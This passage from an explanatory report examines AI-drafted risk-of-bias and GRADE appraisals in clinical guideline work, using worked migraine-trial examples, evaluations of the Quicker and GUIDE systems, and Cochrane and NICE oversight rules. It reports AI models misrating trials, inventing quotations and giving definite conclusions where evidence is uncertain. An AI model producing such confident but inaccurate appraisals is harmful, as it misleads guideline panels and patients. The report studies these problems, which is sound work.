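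| Trial | Weight | Fewer migraine days a month | Correct rating | Accepted AI rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.5 | High | Low |
| 2 | 20% | 2.3 | High | Low |
| 3 | 18% | 1.0 | Low | Low |
| 4 | 17% | 0.6 | Low | Low |
| 5 | 15% | 0.8 | Low | Low |

The pooled estimate is each trial's effect multiplied by its weight, added up:

0.30 × 2.5 + 0.20 × 2.3 + 0.18 × 1.0 + 0.17 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 1.61 days

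With the correct ratings, the high-risk trials carry 50% of the weight, so they don't dominate. Their average effect is 2.42 days, three times that of the other trials, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). The team should therefore use only trials 3, 4 and 5:

(0.18 × 1.0 + 0.17 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.8) / 0.50 = 0.80 days

| | With the AI's ratings | With the correct ratings |
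|---|---|---|
| Estimate from low-risk trials | 1.61 days | 0.80 days |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.02 to 2.20 | −0.03 to 1.64 |
| Lower certainty for risk of bias? | No | No, because the flawed trials are out |
| Lower certainty for imprecision? | No | Yes, by at least one level |
| Certainty | High | Moderate at best |
| Likely recommendation | Strong, in favour | Conditional |

The mistake doubles the estimated benefit. With the AI's ratings, patients would value even the benefit at the bottom of the interval, and a panel could recommend the drug strongly if its side effects are mild. Once the ratings are corrected, the best estimate is less than one day and the drug may not work at all, though a panel might still suggest it for patients who have tried everything else.

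GRADE's check for inconsistency could catch the error. The two large trials found much bigger effects than the three small ones, and a careful reviewer might ask why, or lower the certainty rating. But I², the usual statistic for inconsistency, is 46% here, and some teams act only above 50%. *Effects of rehabilitation and behavior change interventions on physical capacity*, a 2026 review of recovery after back surgery, used that cut-off. The taste of the tablets would have explained the disagreement, but reviewers can't see that from the wrong ratings.

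If trials 1 and 2 instead carried 70% of the weight, they would dominate the estimate, so Core GRADE would keep them in and lower certainty by one level. The AI's mistake would then raise certainty from moderate to high without changing the estimate, and a strong recommendation would be possible either way. However, if the trials had also enrolled the wrong age group and certainty had already been lowered one level for indirectness, the correct certainty would be low, and the mistake would raise it to moderate. That could again turn a conditional recommendation into a strong one.

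An appraisal that is too strict can do the opposite. Suppose all five trials are sound, but a model marks trials 1, 2 and 3 as high risk because their reports leave out routine details. Those trials carry 68% of the weight, so certainty drops a level for no good reason. If it was only moderate before, the panel would probably make a conditional recommendation where a strong one was justified, and some patients might miss out on a useful drug.

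### When the same mistake changes nothing

In another version of this example, the same five trials have the same weights but effects of 1.7, 1.5, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.6 days. The pooled estimate is again 1.61 days. Trials 1 and 2 still have the bitter tablets, and the reviewer still accepts the wrong ratings.

With the correct ratings, the two high-risk trials average 1.62 days and the three low-risk trials 1.60. Because these averages are so close, the team uses all five trials and doesn't lower certainty for risk of bias. It does the same with the wrong ratings, so the estimate, the interval and the likely recommendation don't change.

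Guyatt and colleagues give real examples of both situations. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, colostrum brought full feeding forward by 4.19 days in the low-risk trials and 3.47 days in the high-risk trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers used all the trials, and would have done the same if they had wrongly rated the high-risk trials as low-risk.

A review of corticosteroids for pneumonia was much more vulnerable to this kind of error. The drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.00 day in three trials at low risk of bias, with 1,288 patients, and by 4.41 days in six trials at high risk, with 359 patients. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials. If they had wrongly judged the six small trials to be sound and pooled all nine, the estimate would have been roughly two days, given weights of 69% for the low-risk trials and 31% for the high-risk ones.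 A team that checks only the largest trials can therefore miss an error that doubles the apparent benefit.

An error can also be harmless because of the direction of the bias. A review of the malaria drug primaquine covered trials that hadn't blinded patients or staff. This would normally make side effects seem more common in people who knew they were taking an extra drug, but the trials found slightly fewer with primaquine. Any bias would have worked against that result, so the reviewers didn't lower their certainty in the evidence. A wrong "low risk" rating for blinding wouldn't have changed the certainty for side effects.

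### Which ratings to check first

A team can often work out which ratings matter before it checks any of them. It changes one trial at a time from low to high risk and recalculates the estimate without that trial. For the first set of migraine trials, starting from the AI's ratings, the results are:

| Trial changed to high risk | Estimate from the remaining trials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
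| None | 1.6 days | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 days | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 days | 0.8 to 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 days | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 days | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 days | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 days | −0.03 to 1.6 |

The ratings of trials 1 and 2 most need checking, because a benefit of at least one day becomes doubtful without those trials. A flaw in trial 3, 4 or 5 would not weaken the case for the drug. In the second set of trials, removing any single trial leaves the estimate between 1.5 and 1.7 days.

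This calculation takes minutes, but models tend to repeat a mistake, so a team should also change the ratings of all trials that share a feature, such as those in which patients reported their own symptoms. The team should check whether the new ratings change the certainty level as well as the estimate. The back-surgery review lowered certainty when more than half of the patients came from studies not rated low risk. Under such a rule, if 48% of patients are already in those studies, certainty can drop a level when one more small trial loses its low-risk rating.

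Reviewers may also judge trials by their results. A reviewer who knows that the recommendation depends on trial 1 may look harder for faults in it, or for reasons to excuse them. It would be better to give the list to someone who doesn't know why those trials are on it.

### Quicker and the case for targeted checks

Some systems now go from a clinical question to a draft recommendation. Probably the best known is Quicker, which D. Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind TRoB-1) introduced in 2025 in *Streamlining evidence based clinical recommendations with large language models*. The following account of its results comes from Zhang and Fu's 2026 commentary, *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*.

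The AI system Quicker breaks a question into parts, searches PubMed, selects studies, extracts their data, applies RoB 2 and GRADE, and drafts a recommendation. It used GPT-4o for most of these tasks. In a test with one human reviewer, it took 20 to 40 minutes per recommendation, compared with months for a conventional panel.

Quicker performed worst at the steps that the certainty rating depends on. Only about 72% of the numbers it extracted were correct. Its risk-of-bias ratings agreed poorly with those of guideline panels. It overlooked selective reporting and had trouble with bias from missing data. It also sometimes lowered certainty too far when it worked through the GRADE reasons one by one.

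In one of its mistakes, Quicker classified a small randomised trial as an observational study. If that trial had been the only evidence on a question, the certainty of the evidence would have started at low instead of high, before anyone looked at the trial's quality.

Zhang and Fu propose a version of risk-based sampling for checking Quicker's work. A reviewer would confirm the eligibility of some borderline studies, verify the main outcomes and effect estimates of the most influential trials, review the risk-of-bias ratings with special attention to selective reporting and missing data, and check that the recommendation follows from the evidence. They also want each draft to link its statements to the supporting passages, so panel members can verify a claim without rereading all the studies.

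This is a sensible list that targets Quicker's known weak spots, but errors there don't always affect the result. If Quicker misjudges missing data in a trial that agrees with all the others, correcting it may change nothing. In the pneumonia review, the ratings that mattered belonged to six small trials that might not have looked influential to anyone. Combining the list with the recalculation above would cover both the weak spots and the influential ratings. Zhang and Fu had no access to Quicker and present their safeguards as ideas to test.

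### How well do models rate certainty?

*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. The GUIDE system also covers the whole process, but it brings in human experts at set points. At the quality-assessment step, two AI agents each rate the evidence, and an expert settles the items on which they differ. Lin and colleagues compared GUIDE's output with 12 sets of evidence and recommendations from eye-care guidelines by NICE, which issues national guidance in England. They then repeated the comparison with a GPT-4.1 agent working alone.

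| Agreement with NICE | GUIDE with an expert | One GPT-4.1 agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 82.8% | 69.5% |
| Certainty of evidence | 86.1% | 68.8% |
| Recommendations judged "exactly consistent" | 83.3% (10 of 12) | 50.0% (6 of 12) |

The single agent often rated allocation concealment as low risk of bias just because the report contained the word "sealed". The experts noticed that the other details were missing.

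The table can't show whether worse risk-of-bias ratings led to worse recommendations. Lin and colleagues tested each step separately and gave it NICE's own materials as input, so a wrong rating at one step couldn't affect the next. The lone agent also lacked the second agent and the program that flags disagreements, so the gap between the two versions doesn't measure the experts' contribution alone. The figures are raw agreement, not corrected for chance, so they may overstate how well both versions performed.

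Like any system that sends people only the disagreements, GUIDE can also leave other errors unchecked. In the eye-care test, every remaining extraction error was a number that the system had left out without triggering an alert. These omissions made up only 2% of the data, but they rose to 19% in a further test on 20 sets of evidence from other specialties. Agreement with NICE on certainty in that test was 82%.

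In a third test, errors could pass from one step to the next. The test used six sets of evidence from NICE guidelines published after the model's training data ended, and all six of GUIDE's recommendations pointed in the same direction as NICE's. This is encouraging, but a strong and a conditional recommendation for the same drug would also count as agreeing, so this test would not have caught the mistake in the migraine example.

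Lin and colleagues also used GUIDE to update a NICE recommendation on artificial lenses for cataract patients, while a second group updated it without GUIDE. The update with GUIDE took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of expert time, and the other took 23 days. NICE had advised in 2017 against offering multifocal lenses, and both updates advised considering them. Fifteen outside specialists, who didn't know which update was which, gave the two similar scores, though such a small panel could easily miss a real difference.

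The risk-of-bias ratings were unlikely to change that result. The two AI agents disagreed about missing data in 7 of the 27 trials and the experts settled each case, but every trial had a serious risk of bias overall. Even if the experts had got one or two of those seven wrong, most trials would still have had a serious risk.

The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is building its own tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version that applies fixed decision rules under human oversight. The developers are still evaluating it. Fixed rules should prevent mistakes like Quicker's excessive downgrading, provided the rules are sound, but they can't help if someone wrongly enters "low risk" for a trial with bitter tablets.

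### When the numbers are wrong

Data extraction errors affect a guideline differently, by changing the effect estimates and study weights. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 studies used for five questions in Japan's 2024 sepsis guideline. They ran the models in May and June 2024 and repeated each extraction twice over the following weeks.

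The models correctly extracted between 81.6% and 92.4% of the background items, such as who took part and what treatment they received. For outcome data, such as the number of deaths, they correctly extracted between 27.8% (Gemini) and 80.7% (Claude). The two ranges aren't quite comparable, because a background item counted as correct if about 80% of its information was right, while an outcome item had to have the right numbers. Most errors were missing or incorrect values, and fabricated values were fairly uncommon. Asking Gemini to review its own answers raised its outcome score to 63.0%, but changes to the prompt made little difference elsewhere.

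A missing number can also change how the ratings count, even when every rating is correct. Suppose the first set of migraine trials has the correct ratings, but the model fails to extract the result of trial 3. The two high-risk trials would then carry 61% of the remaining weight instead of 50%. A team that uses the 55% cut-off would decide that they dominate, keep them in the estimate and lower certainty by one level. The estimate would go from 0.8 days to 1.7.

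These models are more than two years old, and newer ones extract data better. The guideline used data extracted by hand, so none of the models' errors affected it.

### Do models reach the same conclusions as expert reviews?

A panel could also skip the separate steps and ask a model what the trials show. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do this with MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model gets the studies on which the Cochrane answer is based, and it can also answer that the effect is uncertain or that there are too few data.

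DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, matching the Cochrane conclusion on 62.4% of questions. GPT-4.1 matched it on 60.4%. Accuracy fell as the certainty of the evidence fell, and the models were worst at recognising an uncertain effect, tending to give a definite answer instead. Prompting them to consider the study design and level of evidence didn't remove the pattern.

If this behaviour carries over to guideline work, it is a problem for panels, because models would be overconfident about the evidence that GRADE is supposed to mark as doubtful. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism. A simpler explanation for some of the errors is that the benchmark supplied the full text for only 114 of its 329 articles and the abstract for the rest. Cochrane reviewers could read about unconcealed allocation or missing patients in the methods section, but a model given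 only the abstract usually couldn't.

Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the individual studies supported the final answer, and 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, since they had used DeepSeek V3 to decide which studies supported the answer. MedEvidence didn't test risk-of-bias ratings, so it can't show whether a model given a correct appraisal would be more cautious. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from the results about how often current ones make this mistake.

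### Has an AI appraisal error changed a real guideline?

None of these studies documents a health guideline that changed because of an AI's appraisal error. Zhang and Fu warn that a wrong recommendation can spread into treatment, quality targets and insurance payments, but give no example. Quicker and GUIDE were mostly tested against guidelines that people had already written, so their mistakes had no effect on patients.

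The lack of a known case is weak evidence that there hasn't been one. To find one, somebody would have to know that a model had drafted the ratings, appraise the trials again, and redo the meta-analysis and the GRADE assessment to see whether the recommendation still followed. Published reviews usually give only the final ratings, not the drafts. Zhang and Fu recommend that guideline developers keep logs of what the AI produced and what people changed, which would make such an investigation possible.

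## What do review organisations and health agencies require?

Cochrane and its partner organisations let reviewers use AI to draft appraisals if they can justify its use, oversee it and report it. Health agencies in England and Canada have similar requirements for anyone who submits evidence to them. But most of these rules describe human oversight so loosely that a checker could formally comply while accepting every draft without reading it.

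### The joint statement of November 2025

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position on AI in all four of their journals. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes six points. Reviewers remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI only if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. People should oversee it, and reviewers should fully report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". The other two points endorse a set of recommendations called RAISE and ask tool developers to follow them.

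Because of the words "or suggests", a team has to declare an AI that drafted risk-of-bias ratings even if people changed half of them and signed off the rest. The same applies to data extraction and GRADE ratings, but teams generally don't have to declare AI used to correct spelling or grammar.

Reviewers should name the tool, its version and the date of use, and explain which parts of the review it affected. They should also give evidence that the tool is sound, declare any interest they have in it and discuss how its limitations might affect the review. "Wherever possible and practical", they should publish the prompts and outputs and describe how they verified the outputs. That qualification is unfortunate, because nobody outside the team can trace a mistake in a guideline back to the AI without the published outputs.

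The rule on justification also has a weakness. Flemyng and colleagues accept that a team may justify using a tool by citing its properly justified use in a similar review. If the first team's checkers missed most of the tool's errors and nobody noticed, that earlier review would be very weak evidence for using the tool again.

JBI's *Global evidence leaders mandate responsible AI use* presents the six points as "mandates", although the statement mostly uses "should". In practice, they are conditions for people who write reviews for the four organisations, whose editors can ask for any missing justification. They don't bind teams that publish elsewhere.

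Cochrane's methods group for rapid reviews, which shorten the usual methods to save time, went further later that month. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) tells review authors not to automate any step fully. A person must verify all AI output, and the protocol must explain how. The paper encourages using AI as a second check on work that one person has done alone, such as rechecking the abstracts a lone reviewer excluded. When AI is used this way, the reviewer decides before seeing any AI output.

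### What RAISE asks for

RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) first appeared in September 2024, expanded to three papers in summer 2025 and has been updated twice since, according to Thomas and Hair in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. In *GUEST*, Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026) cite version 3, dated 13 March 2026. The joint statement drew on an earlier draft but tells reviewers always to use the latest version.

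The first paper divides the duties by role. Reviewers have to take responsibility, report their use of AI and follow the law. Developers should be open about how they built and tested a tool, when it works best and what interests they have in it, and should keep monitoring it. Organisations that produce reviews should write standards for AI into their policies, help their staff follow them and monitor how people use AI. Methodologists, who study how to do reviews well, should evaluate tools impartially.

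The second paper covers building and testing tools. Thomas and Hair note that testing an appraisal tool is hard because someone has to produce reliable reference ratings and then judge by hand how serious each error is. They also expect accuracy to vary between domains. Developers should test a prompt on different studies from those they used to refine it. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, explain why with the example of two medical students. Kai scored 95% in an exam after seeing a leaked copy of it, while Ren scored 68% without seeing it, so only Ren's score is a fair measure of what the student knows.

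The third paper lists questions for reviewers to answer when choosing a tool. They cover the tool's purpose, its training and test data, its validation, its usability, and its transparency and licensing. Based on the answers, the team proceeds, proceeds with mitigations or stops. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, explains that every tool built on a language model currently falls into the "proceed with mitigations" group. She also describes five categories of use, each with its own disclosure.

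| Category in RAISE 3 | What reviewers have to report |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | That they used the tool, with a brief justification |
| Human verification | How people verified the output, and why the use was justified |
| Requires validation within the review | How the team tested the tool in its own review, and why the use was justified |
| Exploratory and supplementary | The same as for validation within the review |
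| Not acceptable | Nothing, because they shouldn't use it |

Thomas and Hair put appraisal in the third category, along with screening and data extraction. Validation here means testing whether the tool performs well on the review in question, for example by comparing its ratings with human ratings for some of the trials. Verification means checking whether the tool's outputs are right.

The public accounts of RAISE differ on whether a team must both verify and validate a language model's work. Flemyng writes that users must either verify the model's output or validate it within the review. On that reading, a team could check every draft rating without ever measuring how often the model was wrong. Thomas and Hair write that lighter tasks, such as drafting text, require verification, while appraisal requires validation, so the team would have to test the model.

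*Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by the review software company Nested Knowledge, gives a third reading of RAISE. According to the guide, RAISE treats AI appraisal as a supplement to human appraisal and warns of a high risk of hallucination. Yet for its own appraisal tool, the company advises experts to "either 100% verify or validate as adequate". A team that chose validation could stop checking ratings after a successful pilot, which is hard to reconcile with using AI only as a supplement. The company stresses that the guide is only its own interpretation, and it has an obvious interest in a looser interpretation because it sells the software.

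The category for exploratory use allows work whose accuracy nobody has established. *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (2026) applies this category to quick AI-assisted maps of the research on a topic, which can help researchers and policymakers decide where a full review is worthwhile. By the same logic, a panel could use unchecked AI ratings to plan its work but shouldn't base a recommendation on them.

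### What health agencies ask for

Much of the evidence that health agencies consider comes from outside the agency, often from the product's manufacturer. NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) sets out what NICE expects of people who submit evidence. They should discuss their plans to use AI with NICE, and use a simpler, more explainable method if one would be adequate. AI should augment human involvement, which in NICE's words means "having a capable and informed human in the loop". Submitters should also validate their AI methods and present the results.

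NICE lists several ways AI might help with a systematic review, including searching, screening, data extraction and writing code for a meta-analysis. The list doesn't include appraising study quality, but this omission neither permits nor forbids it, since NICE says the list is incomplete and isn't an endorsement.

The statement is also provisional. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) describes position statements as "preliminary guidance" for methods still in development, as distinct from NICE's methods manuals. NICE published the statement on 15 August 2024 and lists no later review, so the text predates most tests of AI appraisal. In August 2026, NICE announced it was developing a best-practice framework for AI in evidence generation, synthesis and review.

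Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts the English text, keeping all of its positions and adding points on ethics and Canadian law. In July 2026, the agency issued further guidance on using AI to extract information from unstructured health data, such as free-text records. According to Becaris Publishing's *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance*, this guidance sets expectations for validation and addresses the possible impact of extraction errors. Neither point is specific to reviewers who appraise trials.

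| Text | Binding? | Does it allow AI appraisal? | Checking | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, November 2025 | A condition for reviews with the four organisations | Yes, if justified | "Human oversight" | Tool, version, date, purpose, justification, interests, limitations |
| Rapid reviews group, November 2025 | For Cochrane rapid reviews | Yes, but not fully automated | A person verifies all output | As above, plus prompts and extent of oversight |
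| NICE, August 2024 | No, preliminary guidance for submitters | Doesn't mention it | A "capable and informed" person, plus validation | Use, choice of method, human input, risks and steps taken |
| Canada's Drug Agency, April 2025 | No, a position statement for submitters | Doesn't mention it | Same as NICE | Same as NICE |

Few other agencies had taken a position by late 2025. In *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, Abogunrin, Liu and Higuchi Zerbini (2026) searched the websites of 53 agencies that assess health technologies and found guidance on AI from only three: NICE, Canada's Drug Agency and IQWiG in Germany. Neither NICE nor IQWiG had a formal recommendation on AI for risk-of-bias assessment. Demand may have been low, since only five of the 134 uses of AI they found in published reviews were for risk of bias.

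NICE and Canada's Drug Agency both pointed submitters to the AI working group of the Guidelines International Network, a body for guideline developers. The group was due to produce guidance and resources.

### Reporting checklists

Most journals that publish systematic reviews expect authors to follow the PRISMA 2020 checklist. Northeastern University Library notes that several of its items already cover automation, including item 11 on risk-of-bias assessment. Newer checklists cover AI in more detail. PRISMA-trAIce is a proposed extension of PRISMA, and ELEVATE-GenAI covers language models in health economics, with items on accuracy and fact-checking.

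Cochrane has usefully expanded its template. The version in the joint statement had blanks for the tool, its purpose, the justification and the limitations. The version that Flemyng gives also requires reviewers to state "the degree of human oversight", such as any steps they took to review, verify or override the AI's output. Readers can therefore expect to learn that somebody checked the ratings, but not how many errors the check found.

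### Would the rules stop someone who clicks "accept"?

Suppose an AI drafts 200 ratings for a review of 40 trials. One author goes through them in 25 minutes, an average of 7.5 seconds each, and accepts them all without opening an article. The team then reports which model drafted the ratings and says that a published evaluation supports the model, that the team tested it on five trials first, and that one author reviewed every rating and takes responsibility for the result.

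This disclosure contains nothing false and would probably satisfy the joint statement. Flemyng writes that a team meeting the first three of Cochrane's expectations (responsibility, rigour and reporting) automatically meets the fourth, human oversight. She describes oversight as a conscious, justified decision to use AI. This is a sensible way to define who is responsible for a review, but it does little to make the person checking the 140th rating check it carefully.

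The rapid reviews group's rule is stricter, because accepting ratings without reading them doesn't count as verifying them. But an editor couldn't tell from the disclosure whether anyone had read the ratings. The group doesn't ask authors to measure how well human oversight works, though it acknowledges that such oversight is fallible.

Some of these texts come close to a safeguard against automation bias without quite requiring it.

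| Safeguard | Closest existing rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People rate before they see the AI's answer | Kitchenham and colleagues: in appraisal, use AI only to check human work | It is a proposal for software engineering |
| Someone audits a sample | Flemyng and Lenkewitz: consider rejecting a tool if nobody can monitor or audit its outputs | Whether anyone audits, and how many ratings |
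| Checkers have training | NICE: the person should be "capable and informed" | What training or experience that takes |
| Checkers demonstrably catch errors | Flemyng and colleagues: describe the steps taken to verify outputs | How many errors those steps caught |

Kitchenham and colleagues' rule is the strongest of these because a reviewer who has already rated a trial can't copy the AI's draft. They chose it, however, because software engineering has many types of study and no agreed tools for appraising them, so nobody can measure an AI's performance consistently. Health research has agreed tools, but reviewers apply one of them, RoB 2, so inconsistently that part of this argument still applies.

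Cochrane also has an older rule that could provide much of the protection needed against automation bias. It requires at least two people to appraise each study independently. The joint statement doesn't explain how this rule applies when both people start from the same AI draft. If they count as independent, a team can follow the rule and still lose most of its protection.

ARISMA, a standard proposed by Moghaddam and Alipour, is stricter than the official texts. But as in those texts, its final safeguard is a reviewer's approval of each judgement, which the reviewer could give without reading anything.

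### Principles or measurable requirements?

One good reason to keep the rules general is that tools change quickly, even when no new model is announced. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that providers can alter hidden instructions, filters and the way a system reads PDF files at any time without telling users. A tool that passed a test might therefore fail it a few months later.

How much error is acceptable also depends on the review. Flemyng and colleagues ask teams to consider who will use the review and what would happen if some of its findings were wrong. A mistake that may waste a few days in an early map of the literature could harm patients in a guideline on surgery.

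There is also no agreed human standard from which to derive a pass mark. In a 2025 invitation to a survey on the question, Cochrane's *Recommendations and guidance on responsible AI in evidence synthesis* noted that the field had no consensus on how correct a review should be, even when only humans work on it.

The best-developed attempt to set numerical thresholds is CESAR, a study in which author teams will try AI tools on about 15 Cochrane review updates. Its organisers decided in advance that, in data extraction, they will drop a tool if it finds less than 92% of the data or if more than 3% of its output contains major errors. They also set limits for screening and usability, but Flemyng's account lists none for appraisal.

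These limits show how hard it is to set a threshold. In the six live reviews described earlier, people correctly extracted 86.5% of the available data without AI and 89.4% when checking Claude's drafts. If CESAR measures this in the same way, both methods would fall short of 92%, though both would meet the limit on major errors. A tool could then fail even though people extracted more data correctly with it than without it.

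A single review is also too small to show whether a tool meets a strict threshold. If a team validates a model on 50 ratings and finds 45 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 78% to 97%, so the model could be wrong on anywhere from one rating in 30 to one in five. Larger studies that pool results across reviews, as CESAR does, are much better suited to setting a pass mark.

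Still, principles without numerical thresholds leave each team to decide how well an AI tool must perform. The teams that tested Claude 2 and GPT-4o on risk of bias reached different conclusions from almost the same kappa, and either could have called its conclusion rigorous. Flemyng herself argues that thresholds are essential for accountability and for "preventing the degradation of methods", although there is no agreement yet on what they should be.

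Most of the objections apply to pass marks for the AI, and less to rules about how people work with it. Whichever model a team used, it would make sense to require one reviewer to rate each trial before seeing the draft, and to require the team to report how many draft ratings it changed. Neither rule needs agreement on how accurate a review should be. Rating trials before seeing the draft would take time, so organisations might reasonably require it only for reviews that inform guidelines. Reporting the number of changed ratings would take almost no time, although that number is ambiguous on its own.

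On 23 April 2026, Thomas and Hair proposed Cochrane's four expectations to a US committee that is updating its standards for systematic reviews (National Academies, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*, 2026). Their slides include the new disclosure template, which has a line on human oversight, but no minimum for what that oversight must involve.

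## What do unsupported AI judgements mean for the credibility of reviews?

Few review teams have declared that an AI appraised their studies. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, searched Google Scholar in May 2025 for systematic reviews with a dedicated statement on AI or other automation, and analysed a random sample of 188. In 173 (92%), the review teams said they had used the tools only for writing, such as proofreading or polishing. At most 15 teams therefore declared any other use, such as screening, data extraction or appraisal.

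The statements contain little that a reader could check. Two teams shared their prompts, and two others described in general terms what the model did. Bastounis and colleagues found the wording about human checking nearly uniform and call it formulaic, but they don't count how many teams described such checking. About 70% of the reviews appeared in journals that Elsevier publishes or supports, so many authors may have copied the same template. Only 58 teams stated that two people had appraised the studies independently, and 120 didn't say either way. The search predates the joint statement from Cochrane and its partners by six months, so reporting may have improved since.

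### Why disclosures can't reveal hidden use

Bastounis and colleagues found the reviews in this sample through their disclosure statements, so every review has one. Suppose 1,000 reviews appear in a year, 100 have an AI statement, and 8 of those mention something besides writing. Among the other 900 teams, the number that used a model to draft ratings could be zero or 400. The 100 statements would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to estimate undisclosed use.

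The statements may also be incomplete. A team can truthfully declare that it used ChatGPT to polish its English but omit that it also used ChatGPT to draft the ratings. Authors have more reason not to disclose AI use in appraisal than in proofreading, since an editor is more likely to object to it. Bastounis and colleagues add that some journals require no statement and that some software includes AI without labelling it. Anonymous surveys or usage records from review platforms would give a better estimate of AI use.

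### Why a few bad ratings could damage trust in all of them

The fear that AI will damage the credibility of reviews rests on four claims:

1. Readers trust a review because they can trace its judgements to evidence and because someone answers for them.
2. An unsupported judgement looks the same in print as a supported one.
3. Peer reviewers rarely appraise the studies again.
4. Errors therefore stay in the literature, where other authors cite them.

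If all four are true, a reader who can't tell sound ratings from unsound ones has to discount them all, including the majority that are right.

### Can readers trace a rating to its evidence?

Readers usually can't check how a review team reached its risk-of-bias ratings, even when people did the rating. *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* (Iheozor-Ejiofor, Savović and colleagues, 2025) examined 492 reviews from the second half of 2022, before chatbots could have played much part. Of the 476 teams that published ratings, 11% gave reasons for them and 3% gave their answers to the signalling questions. Only 12% made clear which outcome the ratings applied to, although a study's risk of bias can differ greatly from one outcome to another.

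Some teams may have kept fuller records that they didn't publish, and Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues suggest that journals' word limits are part of the reason. Either way, most readers of these reviews had no evidence to trace, so they were trusting the authors or the journal. The first claim is therefore better at explaining why readers should trust a review than why they do.

Relying on AI can leave a review with nobody who can justify its ratings. If a reader asks why a trial was rated "low risk", a reviewer who appraised it can usually go back to the report and reconstruct her reasoning, but one who accepted an AI draft without reading it has no reasoning to reconstruct, even though her name is on the review.

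Responsibility for unsupported AI judgements could carry real consequences. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) argues that an invented citation may count as misconduct when it functions as data. In a systematic review, the included studies are the data. One could argue the same of an invented quotation in a risk-of-bias table, since the rating depends on it.

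### Does an unsupported judgement look different in print?

Readers can spot some unsupported judgements by reading the comment beside the rating. In *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews*, Barcot, Boric and colleagues (2019) checked whether the ratings for 10,103 trials from 704 Cochrane reviews followed from their comments under Cochrane's guidance, without opening the trial reports. In 1,220 cases (12%) the rating didn't follow from the comment, and 983 of those ratings were "low risk".

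| What the comment said about randomisation | Trials | Rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it was central | 124 | 123 (99%) |
| Only that the groups were balanced at baseline | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| Only that it used blocks or stratification | 679 | 458 (67%) |
| Only that it used envelopes | 247 | 127 (51%) |
| No method at all | 4,586 | 245 (5%) |

Central allocation is evidence of concealment, not of a random list, so the reviewers made the same kind of mistake as in the example of the identical tablets. Many of these trials probably did use a random list, so some of the 983 ratings may be correct but badly explained. Even so, hundreds of unsupported human judgements passed the editorial process of the organisation that wrote the guidance.

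An invented quotation is harder to spot. A check like Barcot and colleagues', which doesn't involve opening the trial reports, would not reveal that the sentence about sealed envelopes was made up.

Fabricated references show how easily invented text can pass for real. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, whose software checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 that matched no existing publication. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The fake references had the correct format, fitted the topic and named real researchers.

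The audit couldn't establish what caused the fabricated references, as Practical Neurology notes, and businesses that sell fraudulent papers may account for some of them. Review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles, but they also tend to have longer reference lists, so this doesn't show that their authors were more careless with each reference.

A reference is also much easier to check than a rating, because software can look it up. Hosseini, a commentator quoted in infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026), considers real but inaccurate or biased AI citations a bigger problem than fabricated ones, and says nobody can yet detect them reliably. It is similarly hard to detect when a genuine sentence doesn't support the rating it is cited for.

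### Do peer reviewers catch the errors?

Peer reviewers probably catch few errors that can be found only by opening the trial reports, though the evidence for this is indirect. At 30 minutes per trial, reappraising 40 trials would take 20 hours. In *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* (Lunny, Jain and colleagues, 2025), trained assessors took a median of 51 minutes to assess a review with AMSTAR 2 and 64 minutes with ROBIS, a similar tool. A volunteer peer reviewer could therefore spend an hour on a review's methods without reading any of its trials.

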